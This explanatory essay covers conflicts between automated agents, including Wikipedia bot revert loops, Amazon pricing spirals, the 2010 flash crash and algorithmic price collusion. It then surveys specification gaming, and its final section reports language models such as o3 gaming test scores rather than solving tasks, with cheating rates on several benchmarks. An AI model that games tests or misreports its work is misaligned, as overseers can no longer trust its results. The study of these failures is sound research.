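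Other routine work also shows up as reverts. When an administrator locks a page, one bot adds a notice, and when the lock expires another removes it. On a page where people report vandals, one set of bots files reports and another clears them once an administrator has decided, which produced 54,946 reverts. But this method would miss a conflict if two bots undid only part of each other's work and never restored an exact earlier version.

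### How much conflict is left

Geiger and Halfaker used edit summaries, the short notes that bots attach to their edits, to get from individual cases to overall figures. They found more than 60 patterns of wording, linked each to a type of work, and checked random samples of the edits. The last column below is the sum of the conflicts they identified, other reverts with "revert" in the summary, and everything they could not classify. All figures are percentages of bot-bot reverts in articles.

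| Edition | Language links | Double redirects | Identified conflict | Possible conflict at most |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| English | 49.4 | 45.2 | 1.39 | 2.9 |
| German | 95.5 | 1.8 | 0.03 | 2.6 |
| Spanish | 79.1 | 14.0 | 0.02 | 6.3 |
| French | 91.2 | 5.8 | none | 1.8 |
| Portuguese | 91.8 | 3.1 | none | 5.0 |
| Japanese | 94.0 | 0.9 | none | 5.2 |
| Chinese | 89.0 | 8.6 | 0.01 | 2.5 |

Across all seven editions the last column comes to 3.5%, which is why the two researchers say that no more than 4% of the reverts were real conflict. The share is above 4% in the Spanish, Portuguese and Japanese editions. The near absence of identified conflicts outside English is also less informative than it looks, because both researchers work mainly in English and say they could not investigate other editions as deeply.

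Their lower estimate is about 0.5%. It counts only reverts made within 180 days, and only where the same two bots had reverted each other more than once on the same page. They then excluded the types they considered routine, which left 3,007 reverts.

The second step removes most of the reverts that had passed the test. There were 30,642 of these, about 5.5% of the total, and more than half involved language links. The reason for setting aside redirects is convincing because the researchers trace a case from start to finish. They argue for setting aside language links mostly by analogy, saying that people rename pages back and forth and the bots follow. This explanation is plausible, but the analogy does not rule out the Oxford team's suggestion that bots might clash because editions had slightly different naming conventions.

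Even if a reader rejected every one of these judgements and counted all 30,642 cases as conflict, conflict would still account for only about one edit in 1,800. Bot-bot reverts were no more than 1% of bots' edits to articles in any of the seven editions.

A better objection is that the two studies cover different periods. Geiger and Halfaker's data include the 2013 clear-out, which accounted for 41% of the English article reverts and was largely routine. Real conflict may have made up a larger share of reverts in the decade the Oxford team studied. Still, Xqbot and DarknessBot were active in that decade, and the Oxford team chose the pair as one of the examples it showed reporters.

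### Two sensible rules and a list of mathematicians

Some of the conflicts were real. The 41 reverts between Mathbot and FrescoBot came from a detail of Wikipedia's link format. A link has a target, the article it leads to, and can also have a label, the text the reader sees. Without a label, the reader sees the target's name.

Mathbot kept alphabetical lists of mathematicians up to date and always wrote both parts. This made sense for most people, since an index puts the surname first and the title of an article does not. FrescoBot tidied links across the encyclopedia, and one of its rules was to remove a label that was identical to the target. According to *Exploring the pages with the most reverts per page*, the two normally worked together well, and the trouble arose over mathematicians with only one name. Take Xenocrates, the example Geiger and Halfaker use:

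1. Mathbot's daily update writes a link with "Xenocrates" as the target and "Xenocrates" as the label.
2. FrescoBot comes by every month or two, finds that the two match, and removes the label.
3. The next daily update finds an entry that differs from what Mathbot would write, and puts the label back.
4. The page is now as it was after step 1.

Neither rule checks whether the same edit has been made before, so nothing in either program could stop the loop. It ran on the list for the letter X from April 2010 to October 2012. According to one sentence in Geiger and Halfaker's paper, each bot reverted the other 41 times, but 41 reverts in total fits better. That makes about twenty rounds in thirty months, or one every six weeks, which matches how often FrescoBot ran.

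Readers would not have noticed, because both versions of the link look the same on the page. The two owners had never disagreed about anything, and the developer fixed the problem when somebody finally raised it on a discussion page.

Mathbot was also involved in a conflict that reflected a real disagreement between people. It linked to redirects and to disambiguation pages, which list several articles that share a name. Mathematics editors found these links useful for keeping track of their subject, but Wikipedia's guidelines discourage them, and several other bots replaced them. Mathbot then put them back. The editors argued for two months, writing 17,500 words, before agreeing that Mathbot would follow the guidelines in the public lists and keep separate lists for the mathematics editors. The log alone would show the same alternation as in the Xenocrates case, but here no developer could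 have fixed the problem until people agreed on what the lists were for.

### One page that nobody updated

RussBot and Cydebot would not have clashed without a human mistake. Wikipedia sorts articles into categories, and a category can redirect to another, much as a page can. Before 20 August 2009, games for one Nintendo console belonged in "Super NES games", and the category with the console's full name redirected there. RussBot looked for articles in a redirected category and moved them to its target. Cydebot made category changes that administrators had listed for it.

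On 20 August editors decided to use the full name instead. An administrator instructed Cydebot to move the articles to the full-name category but forgot to remove the redirect from it. Cydebot moved the articles, RussBot moved them back because the category was still marked as a redirect, and Cydebot then moved them to the full-name category again.

Both bots did what their owners had approved, but after the decision they were following two contradictory human instructions. RussBot's developer noticed, removed the redirect, and suggested to Cydebot's developer a change that would prevent a repeat. Testing either bot alone would not have revealed the problem, which arose only when the administrator updated one instruction and missed the other.

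By contrast, the fastest fight in the data came from an ordinary bug. In July 2016, CyberBot II was supposed to add archived copies to references with dead links, but it deleted part of each reference instead. AnomieBOT, which repaired broken references, restored the deleted text, and CyberBot II removed it again. They reverted each other 41 times in four days on an article about the foreign relations of the Central African Republic, and 396 times in total across 15 pages. CyberBot II labelled its deletions as rescued sources, because a bot's edit summaries describe what its developer meant it to do. As with the *Elite Dangerous* weapons, one part did not work as intended, and its developer soon fixed it.

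### Who notices, and when

The loop that changed nothing visible lasted two and a half years, far longer than the bug that damaged references, which lasted days on the worst affected page. Generalising from two cases is risky, but we would expect this difference if people find these conflicts by noticing damage. If so, a long-running fight may be one that does little harm. Geiger and Halfaker could not find any real conflict that Wikipedians had not already spotted and resolved.

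In the interview *Our knowledge of how automated agents interact is rather poor* (Yasseri, Floridi and Sutcliffe, 2017), Luciano Floridi, another of the Oxford team, concluded that even good mechanisms need rules that promote collaboration. Wikipedia had such rules, but they did not prevent the Xenocrates loop, because the approvals group judged each bot by its task and each task was fine. The loop ended because there was a place to complain and an owner who answered. This supports a weaker version of Floridi's point, that somebody has to be responsible for what two approved bots do together.

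The Oxford team believed that the conflict they had observed was over, because language-link bots had caused most of it and Wikidata had taken over their work. Reverts between bots did fall after 2013, and in Chinese articles they dropped from 19,089 that year to 196 in 2016. But English articles had 13,245 in 2016, almost as many as the 13,512 in 2010, and CyberBot II's bug shows that new conflicts could still arise. Newspapers reported little of this. In December 2017, after the rebuttal had appeared, the World Economic Forum's *What warring Wikipedia bots tell us about our robot future* (2017) still described artificial intelligences that endlessly reversed each other's changes.

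*Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?*, a 2021 student project by Newcomb and Mangane, looked at four busy bots on English Wikipedia during the first three weeks of January 2019 and found no conflict between bots. Nearly all the reverted edits of two of the bots were the bot replacing its own earlier output, as when Cyberbot I updated a vote tally. A third, RonBot, had malfunctioned and put American footballers in a category for players with no declared position, even though many already had one. People reverted 429 of its edits and reported it, and its owner began fixing it within two or three days.

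This is useful support for Geiger and Halfaker, but three weeks is a short time to look for bots in conflict. FrescoBot visited its list every month or two, so the three weeks could easily have fallen between two visits. Newcomb and Mangane also counted a revert only if it came within 24 hours, so most of RonBot's corrections to its own mistakes did not count.

Wikidata is the obvious place to look next, since it took over the language links and bots make most of its edits. Farda-Sarbas and colleagues (2019) collected the requests for permission that bot owners had made there since October 2012. These requests describe what each bot was supposed to do, which the first count of reverts on Wikipedia lacked. Someone would still have to compare the requests with the edits to find a loop like Mathbot's.

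## What happens when programs trade and set prices against each other?

Mathbot and FrescoBot kept reversing each other's changes to how a page linked to Xenocrates, so each round left the page as it had been. Programs that set prices can get into the same kind of loop, but each round may start from a higher price than the last.

### Two sellers and a book about flies

In spring 2011 a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book by Peter Lawrence, on Amazon. Used copies started at $35.54. Two sellers also had new copies, and the cheaper one cost $1,730,045.91. The next day both were asking nearly $2.8 million. Eisen (2011), in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, describes how he kept reloading the page until he had worked out the pattern:

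1. Once a day the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook.
2. Some hours later bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one.

Each full round multiplies the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, so the price rises by 27% a day and doubles in just under three days. These two rules fit Eisen's figures closely. Starting from $1,730,045.91, they give a later price of $3,536,674; Eisen recorded $3,536,675.57. Eight more rounds bring the price almost exactly to its peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April.

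In general, if one seller multiplies the other's price by *a* and the other multiplies by *b*, the price after *n* rounds is the starting price times (*ab*)ⁿ. It rises if *ab* is more than 1 and falls if *ab* is less than 1. Given bordeebook's rule, the price would have fallen only if profnath had undercut bordeebook by more than 21%. Neither rule depended on the book's value, so the price had no level to settle at.

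Eisen guesses that bordeebook set its price 27% above profnath's because it did not own a copy. It had a better record with customers, and if somebody ordered the book, it could buy profnath's copy and keep the difference. If he is right, both rules were sensible, since a seller has an obvious reason to be slightly cheaper than its rival.

Anyone who knew both pricing rules could have predicted the spiral with simple arithmetic, but each seller presumably knew only its own. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) credits profnath with noticing the problem, while Eisen writes only that somebody did. On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon fell to $134.97, again 1.27 times as much. If the spiral began near those prices, it would have taken 51 daily rounds to peak, so both sellers may have overlooked it for seven weeks.

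### The crash of 6 May 2010

Financial markets have many more participants, and their programs respond in much less than a day. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell nearly 1,000 points, then recovered quickly and closed 348 points down. Most explanations begin with the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index and trades only electronically.

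Two American regulators investigated and published their account in the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). According to the summary in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), events ran as follows, in New York time:

1. By 2:30 p.m. worries about Greek debt had already pulled the Dow down by about 2.5%. Standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk since the morning from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion.
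2. At 2:32 a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.
3. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very rapidly and hold little for long, bought some of these contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 again. Volume rose, and the selling program speeded up.
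4. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 these traders bought and resold over 27,000 contracts, largely passing the same ones back and forth, and ended up with only about 200 more. The price fell by 1.7% in those few seconds.
5. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) stopped trading for five seconds. The price steadied, and soon it began to rise.

The selling program was designed as if high volume meant that the market could absorb more contracts. But when fast traders pass a contract around, each trade adds to the volume, even though nobody has agreed to keep the contract. Under the 9% rule, 27,000 such trades would lead the program to sell about 2,400 more contracts, creating a feedback loop that nobody intended. On 6 May, the program sold 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes. The same fund group had once taken more than five hours to sell that many, using both manual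 trading and programs that took account of price and time.

But the order can't be the whole explanation. The program had sold only about 35,000 contracts by 2:45. It sold the rest, more than half of the total, between then and about 2:51, as prices rose rapidly.

Waddell & Reed, the fund manager widely blamed for the order, offered a different defence in a statement quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, saying that its trades were just 1% of the day's volume. A whole day is the wrong period to use for a fall that lasted minutes. Much of the volume also came from traders who bought and sold the same contracts, whereas the fund wanted to sell its contracts and not buy them back. Between 2:32 and 2:45, sellers like the fund sold a little over 80,000 contracts net, and the program accounted for roughly two fifths of them.

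Many people blamed the high-frequency traders. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) examined these traders' role using records that identify the account on each side of every E-mini trade. From the three days before the crash, they picked out the 16 most active accounts among those that bought and sold all day while holding little. On those days and the day of the crash, these accounts together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they would not have absorbed an order for 75,000.

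The researchers then compared second-by-second changes in these accounts' holdings with changes in the price. In the version published in 2017, Kirilenko and colleagues report that this relationship stayed much the same while the price was falling, but changed for the slower traders who also made a living by buying and selling all day.

The fast traders normally took the last contracts available at a given price just before the price moved. On the three ordinary days, they made 34% of the purchases in which the buyer accepted a standing offer. Their share was 58% for the last hundred contracts before a price rise and 15% for the first hundred after it. They did much the same on 6 May. On a calm day, this slightly speeds up small price movements in both directions, but when nearly everyone is selling, it speeds up a fall.

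The 2014 version of the paper concludes that high-frequency traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it". The claim that they contributed is well supported, but the claim that they didn't cause the crash goes further than the data, because their behaving as usual doesn't show that the market would have crashed without them. The 2017 version explicitly avoids drawing causal conclusions from its baseline comparison. Its records also leave out orders that never led to a trade, so they can't show who withdrew offers to buy. The paper and the regulators' account don't independently confirm each other, because the regulators relied partly on an early draft of the paper.

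### Thousands of smaller crashes

If fast programs could turn a market decline into a crash, they might often cause smaller crashes too. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013), in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, claimed to have found such events. They looked for moments when a share price moved at least ten times in a row in one direction and changed by more than 0.8%, all in under 1.5 seconds. According to Gizmodo's *A New Digital World Is Emerging That's Too Fast for Us*, they found 18,520 between January 2006 and February 2011, or about 14 per trading day.

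Johnson and colleagues interpreted these events as a sign of an abrupt shift to an all-machine market. They argued that a program has time for only a few strategies at such speeds, so many programs end up using the same one. The count isn't really in dispute, but it establishes only that prices jumped, not that programs were responding to each other.

A single order can produce the same pattern. Suppose sellers are offering 300 shares at $50.00 and 200 at $50.02, and the next offer is at $50.50. An order for 600 shares at whatever price is available will push the price up by 1%. If those shares came from a dozen sellers, the exchange records a dozen trades within milliseconds, even though no other program has reacted. *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2018) found that one such order accounted for the largest part of the price move in at least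 60% of the events it studied.

*Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) extended this work to 100 heavily traded American shares in each of two later years. It found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021, an increase of 178%. But 492 of the 2021 events fell on one day in January, 444 of them in American Airlines shares, during a short squeeze (a rush by people who had bet against a share to buy it back). Without that day, the increase is 84%. Only 81 shares were on the lists for both years, so it is hard to say how much of even the smaller increase is real.

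In both years, the gap between the best buying and selling prices widened before an event began, and the largest jumps tended to follow small amounts of trading. Events were most common just after the main session opened or closed, when few orders are waiting. Henrichs and colleagues conclude that the likely cause is a brief shortage of standing orders after traders cancel them, and that it makes no difference whether those traders are people or programs.

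This explains most of these events better than a crowd of machines does. Interaction between programs can't be ruled out, though, because the researchers did not have the full record of orders and could not tell who had cancelled them. Programs may have cancelled orders in response to each other before the order that moved the price. A third possible cause is market rules, which *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) blames. American shares trade on many exchanges, and the rules protect only the best price on each. Traders can use a special type of order to sweep very quickly through the worse prices on one exchange, even if other exchanges have better offers behind their best price.

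### One firm's mistake

The American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012, after its programs sent out a large number of unwanted orders over about 45 minutes. The SEC's order of October 2013, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, traces this to a bungled software update. The failure was much more like CyberBot II's faulty edits than like the crash of 2010, although people often mention it together with the crash.

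The new software reused a setting that had once switched on a function Knight had stopped using years before but never deleted. A technician installed the update on seven servers and missed the eighth. When customers' orders arrived there, the setting switched on the old function, which broke each order into smaller ones and kept sending them. It should have stopped once an order was complete, but programmers had since moved the code that kept count. Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven updated servers, which activated the old function on those as well.

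Other firms' programs took the opposite side of Knight's trades, but none of them had to do anything unusual for Knight to lose money. Running a few test orders on Knight's eighth server alone would have revealed the fault, but no test of profnath's program alone would have revealed the spiral in the book's price.

### Programs that arrive at high prices by trial and error

The booksellers' rules stayed fixed, but other pricing programs revise their own rules as they run. Economists have asked whether such programs could keep prices high without being told to. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested this in a simulated market where two firms repeatedly sold similar products.

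Each firm left its price to a Q-learning program, which keeps a table estimating how profitable each action will be in each situation. Here the situation was the pair of prices from the previous round. With 15 prices to choose from, there were 225 situations and 3,375 entries in each table. After every round the program revised one entry:

new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (profit just earned + δ × best entry for the next situation)

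The number α controls how much a single result counts, and δ, set to 0.95, is the weight given to future profit. The programs often picked prices at random early on, and less often over time. They could communicate only through their prices.

If a unit cost 1 to make, the competitive price was about 1.47. At that price, neither firm could gain in a single round by changing its own price. A monopolist would have charged about 1.92. The programs usually settled between these two prices and earned roughly 70% to 90% of the extra profit that monopoly would bring over full competition.

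High prices might only mean that the programs had failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. To test this, Calvano and colleagues waited until the strategies had settled, then forced one program to cut its price for a single round before returning to its own strategy. The other program cut its price in the next round. Both prices gradually rose again over several rounds, and the original cut usually lost money overall. Economists expect a cartel to defend its prices this way, but nobody had programmed either one to do so.

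The main objection is that these high prices still come from poor learning. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Design on Pricing* (2024), Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that programs that learned only from the price they charged reached high prices, while programs that also worked out what other prices would have earned came much closer to competitive ones. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, likewise attributed high prices to insufficient exploration. Learning also took hundreds of thousands of rounds in the original experiment, far more than most shops could give their programs, although a firm could train its program in a simulation first.

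Calvano and colleagues answered in *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine or Spurious?* (2023). They accept that some programs reach high prices even in markets where punishing a rival is impossible, and they call this spurious collusion. They argue that the punishment test separates it from genuine collusion, and that which kind appears depends on how the programs explore. This seems right, but customers pay the higher price in both cases.

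High prices may not require bad learning or threats. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2025), by Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, contains a proof about two sellers. The first adopts any of a broad class of learning programs that are guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best fixed price. The second then chooses whatever earns it the most against that program. Prices end up close to monopoly levels, although neither seller makes a mistake or punishes the other.

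Evidence from real shops is scarcer. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They inferred which stations used it from sudden shifts in how often a station changed its prices and how quickly it responded to rivals. Margins rose after adoption, but only at stations with competitors nearby. Where there were two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted the software, and the increase was 28% in the paper's 2020 draft.

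Better demand prediction alone does not easily explain that pattern, because stations without rivals should then have benefited too. In the draft, margins in these two-station markets began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which would fit programs that learn slowly. But the researchers could not inspect the software, and a fixed rule such as "match any cut within minutes" might discourage price cuts just as well.

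Programs built on large language models don't need the long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had agents based on GPT-4 set prices in a market much like that of Calvano and colleagues. Each agent received past prices and profits, its own earlier notes, and an instruction to seek long-run profit. The instructions did not mention collusion, yet prices settled above the competitive level.

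Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected prices. Prices were lower when the instructions added that undercutting rivals usually brings more sales, though they remained above the competitive level. The agents' notes often mentioned avoiding a price war, but these notes may not reflect what produced the prices, so the effect of the wording is more convincing evidence. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the size of the price rise in this experiment is weak evidence about the models a shop would use today.

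### Pauses and price limits

The five-second pause in E-mini trading is the best-supported safeguard in these cases. The exchange's system pauses trading when a chain of automatic sell orders would move the price more than six index points. Duffy (2010) testified to the Senate that the price fell 12.75 points in about half a second, on sales of only 1,100 contracts, just before the system paused trading. During a pause, traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades go through. An auction then sets the price at which trading resumes.

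Prices turned round at once, so the pause very probably helped, though we can't know what would have happened without it. The market did not return to normal, however. CFTC staff figures reported by FIA, a futures industry association, show that the gap between buying and selling prices soon closed but that far fewer orders were waiting than before. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that the regulators' advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but warned that five seconds might be too short after major news.

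In the market for individual shares, pauses in automated trading made matters worse on the same afternoon. Many firms had set their programs to stop if prices moved too far, and at about 2:45 a large number stopped together. Some firms resumed cautiously and others withdrew. Orders to sell at any price then met whatever offers to buy were left, including one-cent placeholders that firms had posted only because they had to quote a price. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

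Each firm had a good reason to stop trading, since its data might have been wrong. But when one firm stops, everyone else's sell orders keep arriving, while an exchange that halts trading stops the sellers too. The SEC and the exchanges therefore introduced a five-minute pause in trading an individual share whenever its price moved by 10% within five minutes. They also considered limits that would block trades outside a set price range while letting others continue, which would have prevented sales at a cent.

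A price limit would have helped the booksellers too. Eisen noted that neither program had a "built-in sanity check". A maximum of $500 would have stopped the climb there, although both prices would then have stayed near $500 until somebody checked them.

Neither safeguard does much about the high prices in Calvano and colleagues' experiments, because those prices are steady and look ordinary. A marketplace might do better by changing what the programs gain from a price cut. In *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) simulated Q-learning sellers on a site that gives more exposure to those who lower their prices. Customers could benefit, but sometimes only if the site considered sellers' past prices and treated sellers unequally.

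## What do agents that learn or evolve find that their designers missed?

A designer who uses search, as Calvano and colleagues did for their pricing programs, writes a way to score behaviour and a procedure that tries many behaviours and keeps or strengthens the ones that score well. In an evolutionary algorithm, the procedure copies candidate programs with small random changes, making the most copies of the best scorers. In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a numerical score called a reward, and adjusts itself to make actions that led to high rewards more likely. In both methods, the score is the main way the designer's goals shape the program, so the search does nothing to preserve qualities the designer cares about but leaves out of the score.

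Specification gaming, which many researchers also call reward hacking, means scoring well on the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that researchers wanted to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. Instead of learning the difficult task of lifting and placing the block, the arm learned to turn it upside down, which also raises the bottom face. By 2020 Krakovna and her colleagues had gathered about 60 such examples.

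### Stories from digital evolution

The best-known collection of these surprises is older. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists for people who evolve programs, received 90 submissions, and published 32 anecdotes from more than 50 researchers. They sorted the anecdotes into four groups: scores that didn't match the aim, bugs that evolution exploited, results that exceeded the experimenters' expectations, and resemblances to living things.

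In 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks and scored each one on its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like movement, but the score also rewarded falling, and the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over. When a 20-metre tower topples, its middle moves about ten metres sideways, which averages one metre a second over the trial without any walking. Some creatures added a somersault to go further. Sims fixed this by giving each creature time to collapse before he started measuring.

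Fixing one loophole can create another. Peter Krcah, who built on Sims's work, wanted creatures that jump, and first scored them on the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most of the successful ones were about 15 cm tall and jumped about 7 cm, but some were tall towers that stood still. He then scored the height reached by whichever block had started lowest. Some creatures did nearly ten times better, which looked like a great success until Krcah watched them. He saw a heavy head on a long pole that kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, so that the foot swung high into the air.

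Nick Cheney and colleagues found a bug while evolving soft robots to move across simulated ground. To save computing time, their simulator took longer time steps when a robot had fewer cells, and evolution produced robots with only a few cells. During one long step, a robot's lowest cells could sink below the ground before the simulator detected it. The simulator then pushed the cells back up with a corrective force, which gave the robot extra energy and let it move quickly by vibrating. To prevent this, the researchers increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum body size and changed how the simulator chose its time step.

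Other results needed no fix. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici built real robots with two wheels and two light sensors, like Braitenberg's vehicles, and used evolution to set the strength of the connections between sensors and wheels. They wanted to know whether this would produce Braitenberg's own way of steering towards a light, but it often produced other methods. Some robots reversed into the light, and others reached it by spinning in lopsided circles.

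Spinning was a better design than Braitenberg's steering, though it looks wasteful. His steering requires a delicate balance of connection strengths, so few combinations produce it, while a great many produce spinning. The spinning robots also worked at motor speeds too high for Braitenberg's version to correct itself, tolerated differences between individual robots, and got stuck in corners less often.

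The resemblances to biology include an accident in Avida, a system in which short programs copy themselves and compete. The designers of Avida experiments need not set a target behaviour, since programs that copy themselves faster leave more descendants. Reviewers of one Avida paper noticed that the evolved populations fell into two groups, one with programs about as long as their 50-instruction ancestor and one with programs about twice as long. The researchers traced the doubling to the loop in which a program copies itself:

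1. The ancestor's loop copies one instruction, then checks whether it has reached the end.
2. A mutation adds a second copy instruction to the loop, so the check now comes after every two copies.
3. If the program has an odd number of instructions, say 51, the checks come after 50 copies and after 52. The loop misses the end and starts again from the beginning.
4. After 102 copies a check finally coincides with the end, and the offspring is twice as long as its parent.

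Living things sometimes duplicate their whole genome too. The researchers had known that duplication was possible in theory, but nobody had designed this way of doing it.

We can't estimate from these stories how often search surprises people. The organisers asked for surprises and then picked what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Nobody counted the runs in which evolution produced what the experimenter expected, or nothing of interest. The experimenters also reported their own surprise, in some cases more than twenty years later. Lehman and colleagues conclude from the number and variety of the stories that surprise is common, but 32 selected cases can't establish that without a total to compare them with.

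Ordinary papers probably understate how often agents find something their designers missed, because researchers usually repair the fault, run the experiment again and write up only the final version. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying practitioners, which would help estimate how common these cases are as a share of all experiments, although it would still rely on people's memories.

### A boat race and a game of hide-and-seek

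OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players earn points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course, and the researchers assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race.

The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to reach them just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players. Human players had the same scoring system but also knew the game was a race. OpenAI doesn't say how much training the agent needed.

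*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) gives a much better record of how its hide-and-seek agents trained. One to three hiders played against one to three seekers in a simulated arena with walls, two ramps and three to nine movable boxes. Agents could move, grab an object, or lock it in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. Each game lasted 240 steps, and the seekers could not move for the first 96.

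After that, every hider received +1 at each step if all the hiders were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. No agent earned anything for touching a box or a ramp. The agents trained by playing against each other, so each improvement on one side made the game harder for the other. The table gives the approximate number of games before each strategy appeared. The last count and some of the expectations come from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*.

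| Strategy | Games played | Reaction of the team |
|---|---:|---|
| Seekers chase and hiders run away | Early in training | Predicted |
| Hiders build forts from boxes and walls | 25 million | Predicted |
| Seekers use ramps to get into the forts | 100 million | Not surprised |
| Hiders move the ramps far away and lock them | 110 million | Not surprised, and thought it would be the last |
| Seekers ride on boxes to reach the hiders | 380 million | Surprised |
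| Hiders lock all the boxes before building | 458 million | Surprised |

These counts are rough. Baker and colleagues say elsewhere in their paper that their standard set-up needed 132.3 million games, or 34 hours, to reach the fourth strategy.

The team called the fifth strategy "box surfing". A seeker pushed a box up to a locked ramp, climbed the ramp, stepped onto the box and rode it across the arena. This worked because an agent could apply a force to itself even when it wasn't touching the ground, and if it was holding the box beneath it, the box moved too. The programmers had written that rule, and anyone who had considered what it allowed on top of a box could have predicted the result, much as Walter could have predicted his tortoise's dance.

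The number of strategies the agents found depended heavily on the amount of training. Box surfing took roughly three times as many games to appear as ramp defence, so if the team had stopped when they thought there were no more strategies to find, they would have reported four strategies, none of them surprising. Runs with much smaller batches of experience never reached ramp defence in the games allotted to them. The agents also found fewer strategies when the researchers varied the arena less from game to game.

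Hiders also occasionally learned to take a box and run away with it for ever, according to a list of unintended behaviours in Packt Hub. The team responded by deducting 10 points for going too far outside the play area. Hiders pushed ramps out of the arena by exploiting how the simulator handled contact, and seekers launched themselves upwards by running at a ramp beside a wall at the right angle. OpenAI says the six main strategies included some "we did not know our environment supported".

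### Passing the test without doing the task

Software that writes software has a long record of specification gaming, partly because tests are a convenient way to score programs. GenProg, an evolutionary program that repairs faulty code, favours repairs that pass more tests. Lehman and colleagues describe how researchers gave it a broken sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which counts as sorted. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched some stored files. One candidate deleted the files, and every candidate then received full marks.

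Developers now train large language models partly by reinforcement learning on automatically scored tasks, and the resulting models sometimes pass a test without doing the task. METR, an independent evaluator, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 did this in every run on one task from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. The model did so more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench as on HCAST, a broader set of software tasks. METR suggests that this may be because the model could see the whole scoring program on RE-Bench, but the RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and the software around the model was different.

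Telling the model not to cheat made little difference. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of catastrophic risks from AI, reproduces METR's comparison of several instructions. The model cheated in 80% of runs with the original wording, 80% with a plain request not to cheat, and 95% with an instruction to use only methods the task's designer had probably intended. If each figure comes from about 20 runs, as the round percentages suggest, the rise to 95% is a difference of three runs, which is too few to conclude that the instruction backfired, though it clearly didn't solve the problem.

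Rates of reward hacking reported in 2026 vary widely with the test. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which gives models tasks that involve software tools, found rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Rogero reports that METR tested the next Opus model, Claude Opus 4.6, on an early version of another test, MirrorCode, and found that it tried to game the score in about 80% of its attempts. The model and the tasks both changed, so the two Opus figures don't show a trend, but they do show that a rate of 0% on one test is little guarantee of a low rate on another.

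Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had a model review 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems. According to Rogero, the reviewing model judged that 63% of the successful solutions came from retrieving a known answer instead of working one out. This is a share of the successes, not of all 731 runs, and it depends on that model's judgement.

Researchers have tried to rely less on judgement when deciding whether a model has cheated. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini's *ImpossibleBench* (2025) alters coding tasks so that no honest solution can pass, which means any pass shows cheating. Stronger models generally cheated more, although Rogero notes that Claude models were an exception.

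In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern. They gave agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small file reader to an entire operating-system kernel, along with tests that checked each feature separately. They withheld other tests that combined the same features, as real use would. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and smaller models had larger gaps. This measure is less clear-cut than an impossible task, because an honest but weak programmer might also write features that work separately but fail together.

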